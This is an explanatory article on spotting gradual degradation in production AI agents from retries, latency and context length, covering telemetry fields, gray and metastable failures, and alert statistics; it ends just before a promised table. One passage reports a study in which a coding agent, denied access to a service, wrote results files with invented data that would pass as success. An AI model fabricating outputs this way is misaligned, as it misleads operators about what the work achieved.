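# Detecting slow degradation in deployed AI agents from small changes in retries, latency and context

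## What a production agent records, and what counts as drift

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading their results. For example, a coding agent opens files, edits them and runs tests, and a support agent looks up an order and issues a refund. Once an agent is in production, serving real users, it can get worse without failing outright. It may repeat a few more tool calls than it did a month ago, answer a little later, and carry slightly more text from step to step. Each change is too small to trigger an alert. Users of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex experienced slow degradations in 2025 and 2026. The methods for catching these declines early come mostly from statistics and from cloud operations, where engineers have dealt with partial failures for much longer.

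A session is one continuous run of an agent for one user or task. For example, a session might start when a developer asks for help with a failing test and end when the developer closes it. A deployment is one installation of the agent with its own users, tools and settings, such as the copy of a support agent that an airline connects to its booking system. A release is the rollout of a new version, such as the airline's copy moving from version 1.4 to 1.5. A fleet is all the deployments that one operator can observe, so a vendor with twenty customers like the airline has a fleet of twenty.

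### One session, step by step

Telemetry means the measurements a running system records about itself, such as the number of errors in the last hour. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a useful real example because its documentation lists every field. Anthropic divides its telemetry into metrics (running counters), log events (one structured record for each prompt, model request, error or tool result) and traces. A trace records the model calls and tool calls in one session, in order. It consists of spans, each of which records one operation and its duration. Spans are nested, so a tool call sits under the request that led to it.

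Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing payment test. The right-hand column lists fields that Anthropic documents. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Step | What happens | What the telemetry keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer types the task | Prompt length, time, session and prompt identifiers |
| Model call | The model reads the task and picks a file to open | Model name, duration, tokens in and out, tokens read from and written to the cache |
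| Tool call | The agent tries to open the file | Tool name, execution time, size of input and result |
| Error | The path does not exist | A failure flag and an error category such as "Error:ENOENT" |
| Retry | The agent corrects the path and opens the file | A further tool record, this time with a success flag |
| Answer | The agent announces that the test passes | Length of the response in characters |

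The record leaves out the text of the prompt and the answer unless the operator asks for it, so an operator normally sees only how long a session lasted, how many steps it took and how many failures occurred. The table doesn't show whether the payment test really passes. Tracing in Claude Code is a beta feature that the operator must switch on. It starts a new tree of spans for every user prompt, so the operator has to join ten trees by session identifier to see a session of ten prompts as a whole.

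Repeated tool calls are harder to count than repeated model requests. When a model request fails, for example because a server is overloaded, Claude Code sends it again and numbers each attempt inside the span. When the agent itself repeats a tool call, as with the wrong path above, the documented fields for tool results include no retry counter. The operator has to decide what counts as a repeat and pair each failed call with the later call that replaced it. AAIF, a foundation for open agent software, recommends recording retries as a field of every tool call from the first day. Below, the retry rate is the share of sessions in which at least one tool call had to be repeated, so 50 such sessions out of 500 make a rate of 10%.

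The usual summary of response times is p95 latency, the time that 95% of requests stay under. If 950 of a day's 1,000 model calls finish within 12 seconds, p95 latency is 12 seconds. Claude Code splits each tool span into the wait for the user's permission and the execution. Without that split, a user's delay in granting permission would look like a slow tool. Total session time is a poor substitute because, as AAIF points out, a five-minute run of many steps and a two-second answer do not belong in the same alert.

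Context is the text the model can read at a given step, including instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages and tool results. The context window is the most text the model can read at once, for example 200,000 tokens. When a long session nears that limit, the agent can continue by replacing the accumulated text with a summary, which is called compaction. Compaction might reduce an afternoon of debugging from 180,000 tokens to 10,000. Claude Code labels the model requests that perform compaction "compact", so an operator can count them.

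Claude Code's input count excludes tokens read from or written to the cache, so an operator must add those two counts to it to get the full context length. The shared standard for such fields, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, includes cached tokens in the input count. An operator who switches from one to the other without adjusting will see the measured context length jump even though the agent hasn't changed.

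Counting tokens is worth the effort because it can reveal why an agent fails. AAIF describes an agent at Port of Context, a group working on an open specification for agent telemetry, whose runs kept failing partway through. The agent was pulling so much raw text into its context that it hit a rate limit late in the run. Until someone counted the tokens, the cause looked like a flaky tool or a temporary problem with the model.

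### Where drift comes from

Drift is a lasting change in how a deployed agent behaves, whether or not anyone changed the agent itself. An agent that used to read two files before an edit and now reads four has drifted, even if its edits are as good as before. Six sources of drift matter, including the retrieval index, which is the searchable store from which an agent fetches documents, and the server pool, which is the group of machines that answer its model calls.

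| What changed | An instance | Where it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider serves a newer snapshot under the old name | Name of the model that responded, beside the name the agent requested |
| Prompt | An engineer adds three paragraphs of instructions | Prompt version, agent version |
| Tool | A search tool returns whole pages where it used to return excerpts | Tool version, size of tool results |
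| Retrieval index | A rebuild drops a folder of manuals | Data source, identifiers and versions of the retrieved documents |
| Server pool | The provider moves part of the traffic to other machines | Server address |
| User population | A new group of customers brings longer tasks | No field of its own; prompt length and team labels give hints |

The fields for models and servers come from the OpenTelemetry standard for model calls. A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds the agent version, the data source and a conversation identifier that links the spans of one session. For prompts, tools and documents, AAIF proposes a "context receipt", a short list stored with each run that records the prompt version, tool catalogue and documents used. The receipt takes little space and lets an operator tell weeks later whether the index or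 the model changed.

These fields record the changes an operator makes better than the changes others make. A prompt or tool version is easy to log because the operator controls it. The responding model's name reveals a new model only if the provider also changes the name, and it can stay the same when the serving software changes. OpenTelemetry's server address field should hold the address behind any proxy "if it's available", but a customer of a hosted model will often see only the provider's public endpoint.

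A change in how an agent is measured can also look like drift. Before version 2.1.222, Claude Code tagged every model request that followed a call to an external tool server; since then it has tagged only the requests that used the tool's result. Anthropic warns that dashboards built on the tag will show a drop after the upgrade, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The OpenTelemetry standard is still experimental, so the field names a dashboard relies on can change too.

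Some real changes in behaviour are harmless and temporary. For example, every support agent in a fleet may see longer conversations on Mondays because customers saved up their problems over the weekend. This is shared noise, harmless variation that affects many sessions or deployments at once. It can be hard to tell apart from a faulty model release, which would also affect many deployments.

### The older problem that agents inherit

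Cloud engineers use the term "gray failure" for systems that fail their users while the monitors show nothing. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on experience with Azure, Microsoft's cloud, defines the term exactly. A system has an observer, which checks its health, and applications that depend on it. The system is in gray failure when at least one application detects that it is unhealthy but the observer finds it healthy. If both detect a problem, the failure is an ordinary one and repair begins. If only the observer does, the operator has time to act before any application detects the problem.

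In the clearest case, virtual machines had lost most of their network connection, for instance because of a driver bug. The failure detector relied on heartbeats, which are small, regular signals that a machine is running. But the heartbeats travelled through a program on the same physical host and bypassed the broken network, so the detector kept reporting the machines as healthy, and no repair started until a customer complained. A status check on an agent has the same weakness, because a session can end with a clean status code even after the agent has called the wrong tool or spent ten minutes repeating the same steps.

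Gray failure also typically starts with small faults, which the system suppresses. Then users notice that the service has degraded, but the observer does not. Finally, the system goes down, and the observer detects the failure too late to be useful. A memory leak is the standard example. An early warning for agents has to come before the system goes down, and preferably before users notice anything.

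One calculation in the paper applies directly to agents. If a request makes *m* calls, each through one of *n* switches picked at random, the chance that it passes through a particular switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. Similarly, if an agent session makes 30 model calls, each to a server picked at random from a pool of 20, the chance that it reaches the one faulty server is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. Most affected sessions will have only one or two slow or odd steps out of 30.

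Huang and colleagues say that gray failure lies behind most cloud incidents, but they support this with individual cases rather than counts. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 101 reports from 12 institutions about fail-slow hardware, which still works but runs slower than it should. In a recurring pattern, a disk or network card makes an occasional error, and the software around it hides the error by retrying the operation. As errors become more frequent, the retries pile up until the machine is slow all the time. In one report, a loose connector made a driver repeat its reads and writes several times.

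Engineers took a long time to find such faults:

| Time to pinpoint the fault | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Minutes | 1% |
| Hours | 13% |
| Days | 13% |
| Weeks | 11% |
| Months | 17% |
| Unknown | 45% |

In about half the cases where the time is known, locating the fault took weeks or months. The engineers wrote these reports from memory, about incidents bad enough to remember, so the figures are weak evidence about the average slow disk. They also measure the time until someone located the fault, which is later than when someone first suspected one.

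All of this evidence comes from machines and networks. Based on 22 silent incidents in a single assistant system, Wu (2026) argues in *When Errors Become Narratives* that agents inherit this entire class of problem.

### The statistics, and an example fleet

An operator needs a baseline to tell whether a signal has changed. The baseline is the set of values the signal takes when the system is judged healthy, for instance a retry rate of 10% over a good month. The alert threshold is the value at which a monitor notifies a person. Practitioners writing for CNCF, the foundation behind much open-source cloud software, use an agent's rolling average cost per session as the baseline and alert when a session costs more than some multiple of it.

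A healthy signal still moves from day to day, because each day brings a new sample of sessions. The standard error is the typical size of that movement. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent sessions it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With a retry rate of 10% and 500 sessions a day, the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points. A day at 11.3% is therefore not unusual. The z-score is a deviation from the baseline divided by its standard error, so a day at 14% has a z-score of (14 − 10)/1.34, or about 3. Z-scores have no units, so they can be used to compare changes in retry rate with changes in latency (in seconds) or context length (in tokens).

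A false alarm is a notification sent when nothing has changed. If the operator sets the threshold at 14%, a healthy deployment will cross it by chance about once every two years. Detection delay is the time from the start of a real change to the alarm, so a fault that begins on 2 March and triggers an alarm on 23 March has a detection delay of 21 days. With a single daily threshold, an operator can shorten the delay only by accepting more false alarms.

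A hypothetical fleet has 20 deployments, each running 500 sessions a day. Its retry rate, the share of sessions with a repeated tool call, is 10%. Then an unnoticed change raises the rate to 11% in every deployment at once, and it stays there. In a single deployment, the number of such sessions rises from 50 to 55 a day on average. The increase is one percentage point and the standard error is 1.34 points, so the z-score is 0.75. A healthy deployment has 55 or more such sessions on about one day in four.

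Latency and context length also rise, each by 0.75 of its own standard error. The three measures would be unlikely to move by equal amounts in a real fleet, but equal shifts keep the arithmetic simple. Each is a weak signal: a real deviation from the baseline that is too small to cross its own alert threshold. There is no visible failure, meaning one that users notice or that triggers ordinary alerts, such as an outage, a failed task or a wave of complaints.

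The standard error of 1.34 points is slightly too low because the formula treats sessions as independent, and they are not fully independent. A developer who opens ten sessions on the same broken repository may cause ten retries with one underlying cause, so the daily rate varies more than the formula implies. Across the fleet, the change adds 100 sessions with a retry to the usual 1,000 a day, or about five on each of the twenty dashboards.

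## How retries, latency and context change as an agent gets worse

In the example fleet, the retry rate rose from 10% to 11%, and latency and context length crept up, but no user noticed anything. This can happen because an agent and the software around it recover from most errors by doing extra work. That work takes time, adds text to the context, and leaves records in the telemetry even when every task succeeds.

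### How retries and fallbacks hide errors

Suppose a tool call fails with probability *p*, and the software can retry it up to twice. The user sees a failure only if all three attempts fail, which has probability *p*³ if the attempts are independent.

| Per million calls | *p* = 2% | *p* = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| First retries | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Second retries | 400 | 1,600 |
| Visible failures | 8 | 64 |

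When *p* doubles, visible failures grow eightfold, but 64 failures in a million calls are still easy to miss. First retries rise from 2% to 4% of all calls, which gives an operator 20,000 more events to count per million calls.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the example fleet. If each session makes five tool calls, a retry rate of 10% means that about 2.1% of calls fail, and a rate of 11% means about 2.3%. This increase adds only about one visible failure a week across the fleet.

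Independence means that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This is roughly true of a dropped connection, but not of an expired password or a server that stays overloaded for several minutes. If each retry has a 50% chance of failing, visible failures at *p* = 2% are 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5,000 per million, and they double to 10,000 when *p* doubles. Retries hide fewer of these errors, so ordinary alerts have a fair chance of catching them. The retry rate is most useful as an early warning when errors are brief and scattered.

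A retry can also hide damage. When a call times out, the tool may have completed the action and lost only the reply. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compared agents that simply retried with agents that first checked whether the action had gone through. Those that didn't check often repeated actions that had already succeeded. A support agent could refund a customer twice this way, and the telemetry would show one retry followed by a success.

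The calculation above fits retries that software makes automatically. When the model itself decides whether to repeat a call, the retry rate also depends on the model and on how the error reaches it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave open models several kinds of simulated tool errors. After a temporary error, the right response was to repeat the same call, but five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37% of cases. When the error appeared in a note in the user's message instead of the tool's result, those five models almost always responded correctly. An operator who changes the model or the error format can therefore change the retry rate even if the tools fail as often as before.

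Models also repeat calls that cannot succeed. In a small test, Woo and colleagues gave the coding agent Qwen Code six tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. With unmodified error messages, the agent averaged 7.7 requests per task with an 8-billion-parameter model and 3.8 with a 32-billion-parameter one. In two of the six runs with the smaller model and three of the six with the larger one, the agent then wrote a results file with invented data. An operator who checked only that the file existed would count those runs as successes.

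Fallbacks hide errors in much the same way as retries. A fallback is a substitute that takes over when the first choice fails, such as a cheaper model or a simpler version of a tool. Pan, in *The Agent That Refuses to Fail Loud*, writes that an agent's software may also silently fix malformed output, or reuse the previous tool result when a new lookup returns nothing. Engineers usually have a good reason for adding each of these, but together they can keep the error rate at zero while the answers get worse.

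Pan describes a team that believes its fallback model handles 3% of peak traffic and discovers that it handles 12%. He gives no source for these figures. If the main model answers 90% of requests correctly and the fallback 80%, that increase would lower overall accuracy from 89.7% to 88.8%. Users see no errors in either case. Pan recommends recording every use of a fallback as a separate event and setting alerts on the trend, since any fixed level will look normal to a team that has never measured it.

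### Failed attempts in the context

When an agent retries, the failed call and its error message normally stay in the context. They can help the agent choose a better call, but they can also make the next error more likely. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, calls the harmful effect "context contamination" and proposes a simple model of it.

In Yang's model, a task consists of *T* tool calls, and an attempt succeeds only if every call succeeds. On the first attempt, each call fails with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt, the context contains its remains, and each call then fails with a higher probability, ε₁. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is therefore

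p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T for the first attempt and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T for every later one.

The chance of success within *K* attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K − 1)].

If ε₁ equals ε₀, the attempts are independent and the formula reduces to the usual 1 − (1 − p₀)^K. If ε₁ is much larger than ε₀, extra attempts add little to the chance of success. The model also implies that an agent should always clear its context before retrying, because a clean start restores the lower error rate.

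Yang applies the model to results from a coding agent called Verdent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* gives a success rate of 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, the success rate within three would have been 98.6%. Under Yang's formula, the gap implies that each later attempt succeeds only 11.3% of the time. With eight calls per attempt, the error rate per call rises about sevenfold, from 3.4% on the first attempt to 23.9% on later ones.

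That factor of seven is weak evidence for contamination. Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001, but a close fit was guaranteed because he calculated the model's one unknown value from the single figure it then matches. Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but does not say that the later attempts could see the earlier ones. A simpler explanation is that some issues are too hard for the agent, so it fails on them every time. Yang's comparison data support this. Two other agents, USEagent and OpenHands, started every retry with a fresh context, yet over five attempts they fell 37 and 35 points short of what independent attempts would achieve. Verdent's shortfall over three attempts was 17 points.

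Yang also derives a rule for the best number of calls per attempt. Operators shouldn't use it, because the proof contains a sign error. Under the paper's own approximation, the recommended number gives the lowest chance of success.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tests this more directly. It measured how likely each of six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, was to write a particular wrong tool call before and after the context recorded that the call had failed. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always picked the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

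Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. The call alone accounted for 83% of the effect. The models were mostly copying text in their context, and instructing them not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Clearing the context, which Yang recommends, made exact repeats 2.6 times as common in Gumaan's tests. A model that always picks the most likely next token will repeat its mistake if it gets the same context again, so clearing the context helps only if something makes the next attempt different. Yang assumes that each fresh attempt has an independent chance of success, which is closer to the truth when the model samples its answers at random.

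Commercial agents run on far larger models than the ones Gumaan tested. Within a model family, his larger models showed a weaker effect, but he warns against extending that trend to models he didn't measure. Woo and colleagues tested larger models and got mixed results. At failure points they inserted into real coding sessions, Qwen3.6-27B took the right next step in 58% of cases when the failed call stayed in the context, followed by a note with advice, and in 46% when they removed the call and kept the note. A second model showed no clear difference, and all the failure points came from six sessions. It is still unclear whether keeping a failed call in the context does more harm than good for large models, and the answer probably depends on how the agent's software presents the call.

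### How accuracy depends on context length

A growing context can reduce accuracy even when it contains no failed calls. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes. They gave models a dictionary assigning a number to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves, so they could choose how many of the earlier answers were wrong.

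When every earlier answer in the history was correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length alone. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect. When the researchers put wrong answers into the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, including for the largest models. However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

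The task is artificial, and an agent's work is much more varied, so Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. Judging by hand, they estimated that in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, the agent had kept repeating or building on its earlier mistakes. However, a run that goes wrong for some other reason can look similar.

Added text can harm some parts of an agent's work more than others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models keep a written counter and add one to it at every step while they worked on a small task. It found that inserted blocks of text damaged the counter far more than the work within each step. An agent with the same weakness might handle each file correctly but lose track of which files it had finished. It would then reopen some of them, and the operator would see extra tool calls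 without any errors.

Irrelevant material also misled larger models in agent tasks. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 traces from three open models that worked with files, spreadsheets and databases. Some tasks included tables irrelevant to the question, and Roig identifies wrong reasoning from such distractors as one of four recurring types of failure. Another was unreliable execution on demanding tasks, including malformed tool calls and loops. All three models ran without a separate reasoning phase.

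None of these measurements covers the commercial agents in use in late 2026, but they suggest that token count alone is a poor predictor of accuracy. A context of 100,000 tokens may be harmless if its contents are correct and relevant, but a large number of errors may reduce accuracy even in a much shorter one.

Small losses of accuracy per step add up over a session. Sinha and colleagues give a formula for the number of steps that a model can complete without a single mistake in half of its attempts:

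H = ln(0.5) / ln(a),

where *a* is the accuracy of one step. At 99.5% accuracy, H is about 138 steps. At 99%, it is about 69, so half a percentage point per step halves the length of task that the model can manage. The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and that the model never corrects itself. Real agents do correct many of their mistakes, and each correction takes at least one more step.

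### Four causes of higher latency

An agent can become slower for four reasons that look alike on a chart of total session time.

| Cause | Example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing | Model calls wait for a busy server | Calls with short inputs slow down too, mainly at busy hours |
| Longer inputs | The model must process 60,000 tokens instead of 40,000 | Calls with the same token count take as long as before |
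| More steps | The agent makes 33 model calls where it used to make 30 | Session time rises, but time per call doesn't |
| Longer timeouts | A stuck command runs for 120 seconds instead of 30 | Many durations sit exactly at the time limit |

As a server gets busier, queueing delay grows slowly, then very fast. In the simplest textbook model, with one server and requests that arrive at random, the average response time is S/(1 − u), where S is the time the work takes and u is the share of time the server is busy. If the work takes one second, the average response time is 5 seconds at 80% use, 6.7 seconds at 85% and 10 seconds at 90%. Servers that run AI models handle many requests at once, so their numbers differ, but they also slow down sharply as they approach capacity.

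The server processes a long input faster when most of it is cached. A change that breaks the cache can therefore raise latency even when context length stays the same, which is another reason to record cached tokens separately.

Longer timeouts, which OpenAI later found in Codex, are hard to see in p95 latency. If 3% of tool calls get stuck, they are already among the slowest 5%, so p95 latency is the same whether they run for 30 seconds or 120. To notice the change, an operator would have to look at the slowest 1% of calls or at the average.

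An agent also doesn't send fewer requests when a tool slows down. Pan points out in *The Degradation Signals Your Agent Never Receives* that an agent normally receives only the response to its latest request, and treats a reply after 1.8 seconds just like one after 0.18 seconds. A human operator who saw a service slow down tenfold might wait or send fewer requests. The agent keeps calling at full speed until some of its calls time out, and then its retries add to the load.

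### When retries cause more failures

Retries can keep a system overloaded after the original problem has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). A metastable failure needs a trigger, such as a burst of traffic, and a sustaining effect that keeps the system in its bad state after the trigger has passed. Brooker (2021) notes that control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well, but the term has remained in use in cloud engineering.

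Charapko (2024) uses a hypothetical service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 750. Suppose its clients try each request up to three times. The failure then develops as follows:

1. A short burst of traffic pushes the load above 1,000 requests per second, and a queue forms.
2. Requests wait so long that the clients time out and send them again.
3. The burst ends, but the service now receives up to 3 × 750 = 2,250 requests per second.
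4. The queue keeps growing, and the service spends its capacity on requests whose senders have already given up.

At a normal load of 300 requests per second, the same service would recover on its own, because even 900 attempts per second are within its capacity. At 750 requests per second, it works just as well on an ordinary day but can't recover from a large enough burst. Slow drift can move a service from the safe range into the vulnerable one without any visible change. If agents start making 10% more calls per session, the load rises from 750 to 825 even if the number of users stays the same.

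Retrying at several layers makes this much worse. Pan calculates that if each of five services in a chain tries three times, one request can turn into 3⁵ = 243 calls. He describes this as three retries per layer, but a first attempt plus three retries is four tries, which would give 4⁵ = 1,024 calls.

Drawing on published incident reports, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, attribute at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services to metastable failures. In slides on the same survey, Huang (2022) reports that retries helped sustain the failure in more than half of the cases and that outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours. These incidents involved conventional services. The mechanism should carry over to agents, which depend on the same kind of services and retry on several levels, but this is an inference.

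A retry budget breaks the loop by limiting retries to a fixed share of normal requests. For example, a client might get one retry for every ten new requests and give up immediately once it has none left. In Charapko's example, a budget of 10% limits the load to 825 requests per second, which leaves enough spare capacity to clear the queue. The same budget would fail at a normal load of 950, because retries could raise the load to 1,045 requests per second, which exceeds the capacity. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulations so that engineers can work out such limits for their own services.

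AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* recommends retry budgets for agents, with waiting times that grow after each failure and vary at random so that many clients don't retry at the same moment. It also advises operators to classify errors first and retry only the temporary ones. The budget has to cover calls that the model repeats as well as automatic retries, because otherwise the model can keep issuing the failed call as a new request.

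Once a client's retry budget runs out, its retry rate no longer shows how many calls are failing. In normal operation, when 2% of calls need a retry, a 10% budget has no effect. During an overload, retries level off at 10% of requests, however many calls fail. Operators should therefore record how often the budget blocks a retry.

### Why the signals move together, and when they improve

The three signals often rise together because a single failed call can affect all of them. Suppose a search fails at step 5 of a 30-step session and adds 1,500 tokens to the context. The agent repeats the search, so the session counts towards the retry rate and takes one more step. The remaining 25 model calls each process the extra 1,500 tokens, which makes them slightly slower. If the failed call also makes another mistake more likely, the cycle starts again. In a long session, the extra text can trigger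 compaction earlier, and the agent may then have to look up details that the summary left out. Compaction also contributed to the problems in Codex.

Other problems affect only some of the signals. A busy model server raises latency but does not lengthen the context. A search tool that starts returning whole pages lengthens the context and slows the model calls without causing retries.

A change that makes an agent worse can also improve signals such as latency and token count. A model that reasons less answers sooner and writes fewer tokens, as happened when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code. Sinha and colleagues show how much reasoning can matter. When they asked for the sum of several dictionary entries in a single answer, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. A fallback to a smaller model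 can also reduce latency. In Pan's opening example, p95 latency looks slightly better than the week before while quality is already falling.

The retry rate can fall for bad reasons too. If an operator switches to a model that gives up after a temporary error, as most models in Woo and colleagues' first experiment did, the agent will repeat fewer calls and leave more tasks unfinished. Context length drops when a rebuilt retrieval index loses a folder of manuals, because the agent has less to read. An alert that responds only to increases would miss these changes, so operators also need to investigate unexplained decreases.

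## Why each deviation stays below its alert threshold

Operators set alert thresholds well above the baseline so that chance variation in the daily rate doesn't cause frequent false alarms, but this means small changes can stay below the threshold. In the example fleet, where the retry rate rises from 10% to 11%, lowering the threshold to 10.5% would catch the change in any one deployment on almost two days out of three. It would also trigger an alert for a healthy deployment on more than one day in three.

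### False alarms from many checks

The operator of the example fleet checks three signals in each of 20 deployments every day, or 60 checks in total. Each check sends an alert when its signal is more than a set number of standard errors above the baseline. If the daily noise follows a normal distribution, a healthy signal exceeds a limit of 3 standard errors with a probability of 0.00135. Sixty checks therefore produce 60 × 0.00135 = 0.081 false alarms a day, or about one every 12 days. A limit of 2 standard errors produces more than one a day.

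| Limit | False alarms in the healthy fleet | Chance per day that one check catches the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 1.4 per day | 10.6% |
| 2.5 standard errors | One every 2.7 days | 4.0% |
| 3 standard errors | One every 12 days | 1.2% |
| 4 standard errors | One every 17 months | 0.06% |

The last column applies to the change in the example fleet, which moves every signal by 0.75 standard errors. With a limit of 3, each check catches it about once every 82 days. Together, the 60 checks still send about five alerts a week, far more than in a healthy fleet. But the alerts come from different dashboards, and the signal is usually back under its limit the next day, so each alert looks like a false alarm to an engineer who opens one dashboard at a time.

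These limits cover only increases. Decreases can also be a bad sign, but adding limits for them doubles the number of false alarms. The true number is probably even higher, because sessions aren't fully independent. If the daily variation is 20% larger than the formula implies, a limit of 3 works like a limit of 2.5, and a false alarm comes every 2.7 days. Shared noise also makes false alarms arrive together, so ten dashboards might send alerts on the same busy Monday.

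Checking every hour instead of once a day raises the number of daily checks from 60 to 1,440, which produces about two false alarms a day at a limit of 3 standard errors. Each hourly check also covers only about 21 sessions, so a rise of one percentage point is 0.15 standard errors, far below that limit.

Meta faced this problem on a much larger scale. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches the company's server measurements for small performance losses. In one month, its first stage flagged 3.96 million possible changes on a single platform. Later stages removed temporary disturbances, seasonal patterns and duplicates, and developers received 217 reports. They gave a clear verdict on 70 of these, of which 21 were false alarms.

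The same team tested three standard detection algorithms from Yahoo on about 35,000 series of measurements. Only one could keep its false alarm rate below 2%, and at that setting it missed 84% of the 76 real regressions. The test included only regressions that FBDetect had already found, so it gives little information about how many FBDetect misses. It does show how many regressions a general-purpose detector can miss when engineers tune it to a tolerable number of false alarms.

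### How an average dilutes a fault

Thresholds work even less well when a fault affects only some sessions. If a share *f* of sessions is affected, and the fault raises the retry probability in each of them by *d*, the average over all sessions rises by only *f*·*d*. The number of sessions needed to detect such a rise is roughly

n = (z_a + z_b)² × p(1 − p) / (f·d)².

Here *p* is the baseline retry rate, z_a is the alert limit in standard errors, and z_b sets the chance of detection (0.84 for 80%). The standard error of a rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of an alert, the rise, f·d, has to exceed the limit by 0.84 standard errors, so it must equal (z_a + z_b) standard errors. Solving for *n* gives the formula.

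With *f* = 0.8%, *d* = 20 points, *p* = 10% and a limit of 3, the average rises by 0.16 points. The formula gives about 520,000 sessions, which the example fleet takes 52 days to produce. The 20 points are hypothetical, but the 0.8% comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which reports that a routing error initially affected that share of requests to one Claude model in August 2025.

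The formula is approximate. It assumes independent sessions, normally distributed noise and a baseline that the operator knows exactly, and it ignores the small change in variance that the fault causes. If the operator has to estimate the baseline from an equally large sample, the required number of sessions doubles. Most importantly, halving the share of affected sessions quadruples the number needed, because that share is squared in the denominator.

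A change that affects every session equally is easier to detect, but detecting the rise from 10% to 11% in a single deployment still takes about 13,300 sessions, or 27 days. A daily check uses only one day of that data, whereas methods such as cumulative sums use all of it.

Isolating the affected sessions greatly reduces the number of sessions needed to detect the change. With *f* = 1 and *d* = 20 points, the formula gives 33 sessions, or about 41 after correcting for the larger variance at a retry rate of 30%. The fleet produces 80 affected sessions a day, so detection takes about half a day.

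The operator rarely knows in advance which sessions to isolate, and every way of dividing the fleet adds checks that can raise false alarms. The better detection is often worth the extra alarms. Suppose the fault is in one of 125 server groups, each handling 80 sessions a day, and the operator sets an alert for any group with 19 or more sessions that include a retry in a day. The 125 checks together then produce about one false alarm a month, while the faulty group triggers its alert on about nine days out of ten. The operator can run these checks only if the telemetry records each session's server group.

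FBDetect relies on the same principle. A rise of 0.005 percentage points in a service's total processor use is almost invisible. But if it comes from one subroutine (a small named part of the program) that accounts for 0.1% of the total, that subroutine's own use rises by 5%. Yoon and colleagues estimate that without reducing variance in this way, collecting enough samples would take weeks to years, even at Meta.

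Dividing the data also creates a new type of false alarm. When a programmer moves code from one subroutine to another, the second one seems slower although the total time hasn't changed. Such moves explained 34% of the apparent regressions in subroutines. Counts for each tool would shift in a similar way if an agent switched from one search tool to another.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

Averages over customers can hide a fault just as averages over sessions can. Atlassian's *Catching and mitigating performance regressions at scale in Jira Cloud* describes a change in late October 2025 to Jira, the company's work-tracking software. The change made two operations much slower for some customers and had little effect on the rest, so the slowdown barely showed in the aggregate figures. Atlassian noticed it because a separate check for each customer flagged 20 of the largest customers.

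Atlassian compares each customer with its own history because applying one fixed threshold to every customer separately would trigger constant alerts for those whose data always makes Jira slow. A customer with very fast responses could also see them become much slower without ever reaching the threshold.

A baseline calculated from recent data can hide gradual drift because the baseline moves with it. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns that fixed thresholds miss gradual drift in agents. It recommends baselines that update automatically, with weekly windows for agents that engineers are still changing often. If the retry rate rises by 0.1 points a week, it goes from 10% to 12% in 20 weeks. But each week's rate is at most about 0.1 points above the previous week's average, which is less than a tenth of a standard error.

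The rolling-average cost alert that CNCF describes has a similar weakness. If every session becomes 10% more expensive, the average soon rises by 10% and the threshold rises with it, so the number of alerts returns to its old level. An operator can avoid this by keeping a second baseline from a period when the agent was known to work well, and changing it only after a review.

Google is more skeptical of automatic thresholds than AWS is. *Monitoring Distributed Systems* reports that Google's teams avoid "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds, because the rules that alert people should be simple and easy to understand. AWS sells a service that learns thresholds, so it has a commercial interest in its advice. Neither company offers a measured comparison for agents.

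### Why p95 latency barely moves

Like longer timeouts, a slowdown in normally fast requests can go unnoticed in p95 latency if it affects fewer than 1% of them. Suppose a deployment makes 1,000 requests a day, with a median latency of 4 seconds and a p95 of 12 seconds, and a fault affects a random 0.8% of requests. The table is based on a lognormal distribution of response times, a common model in which most requests are quick and a few are much slower.

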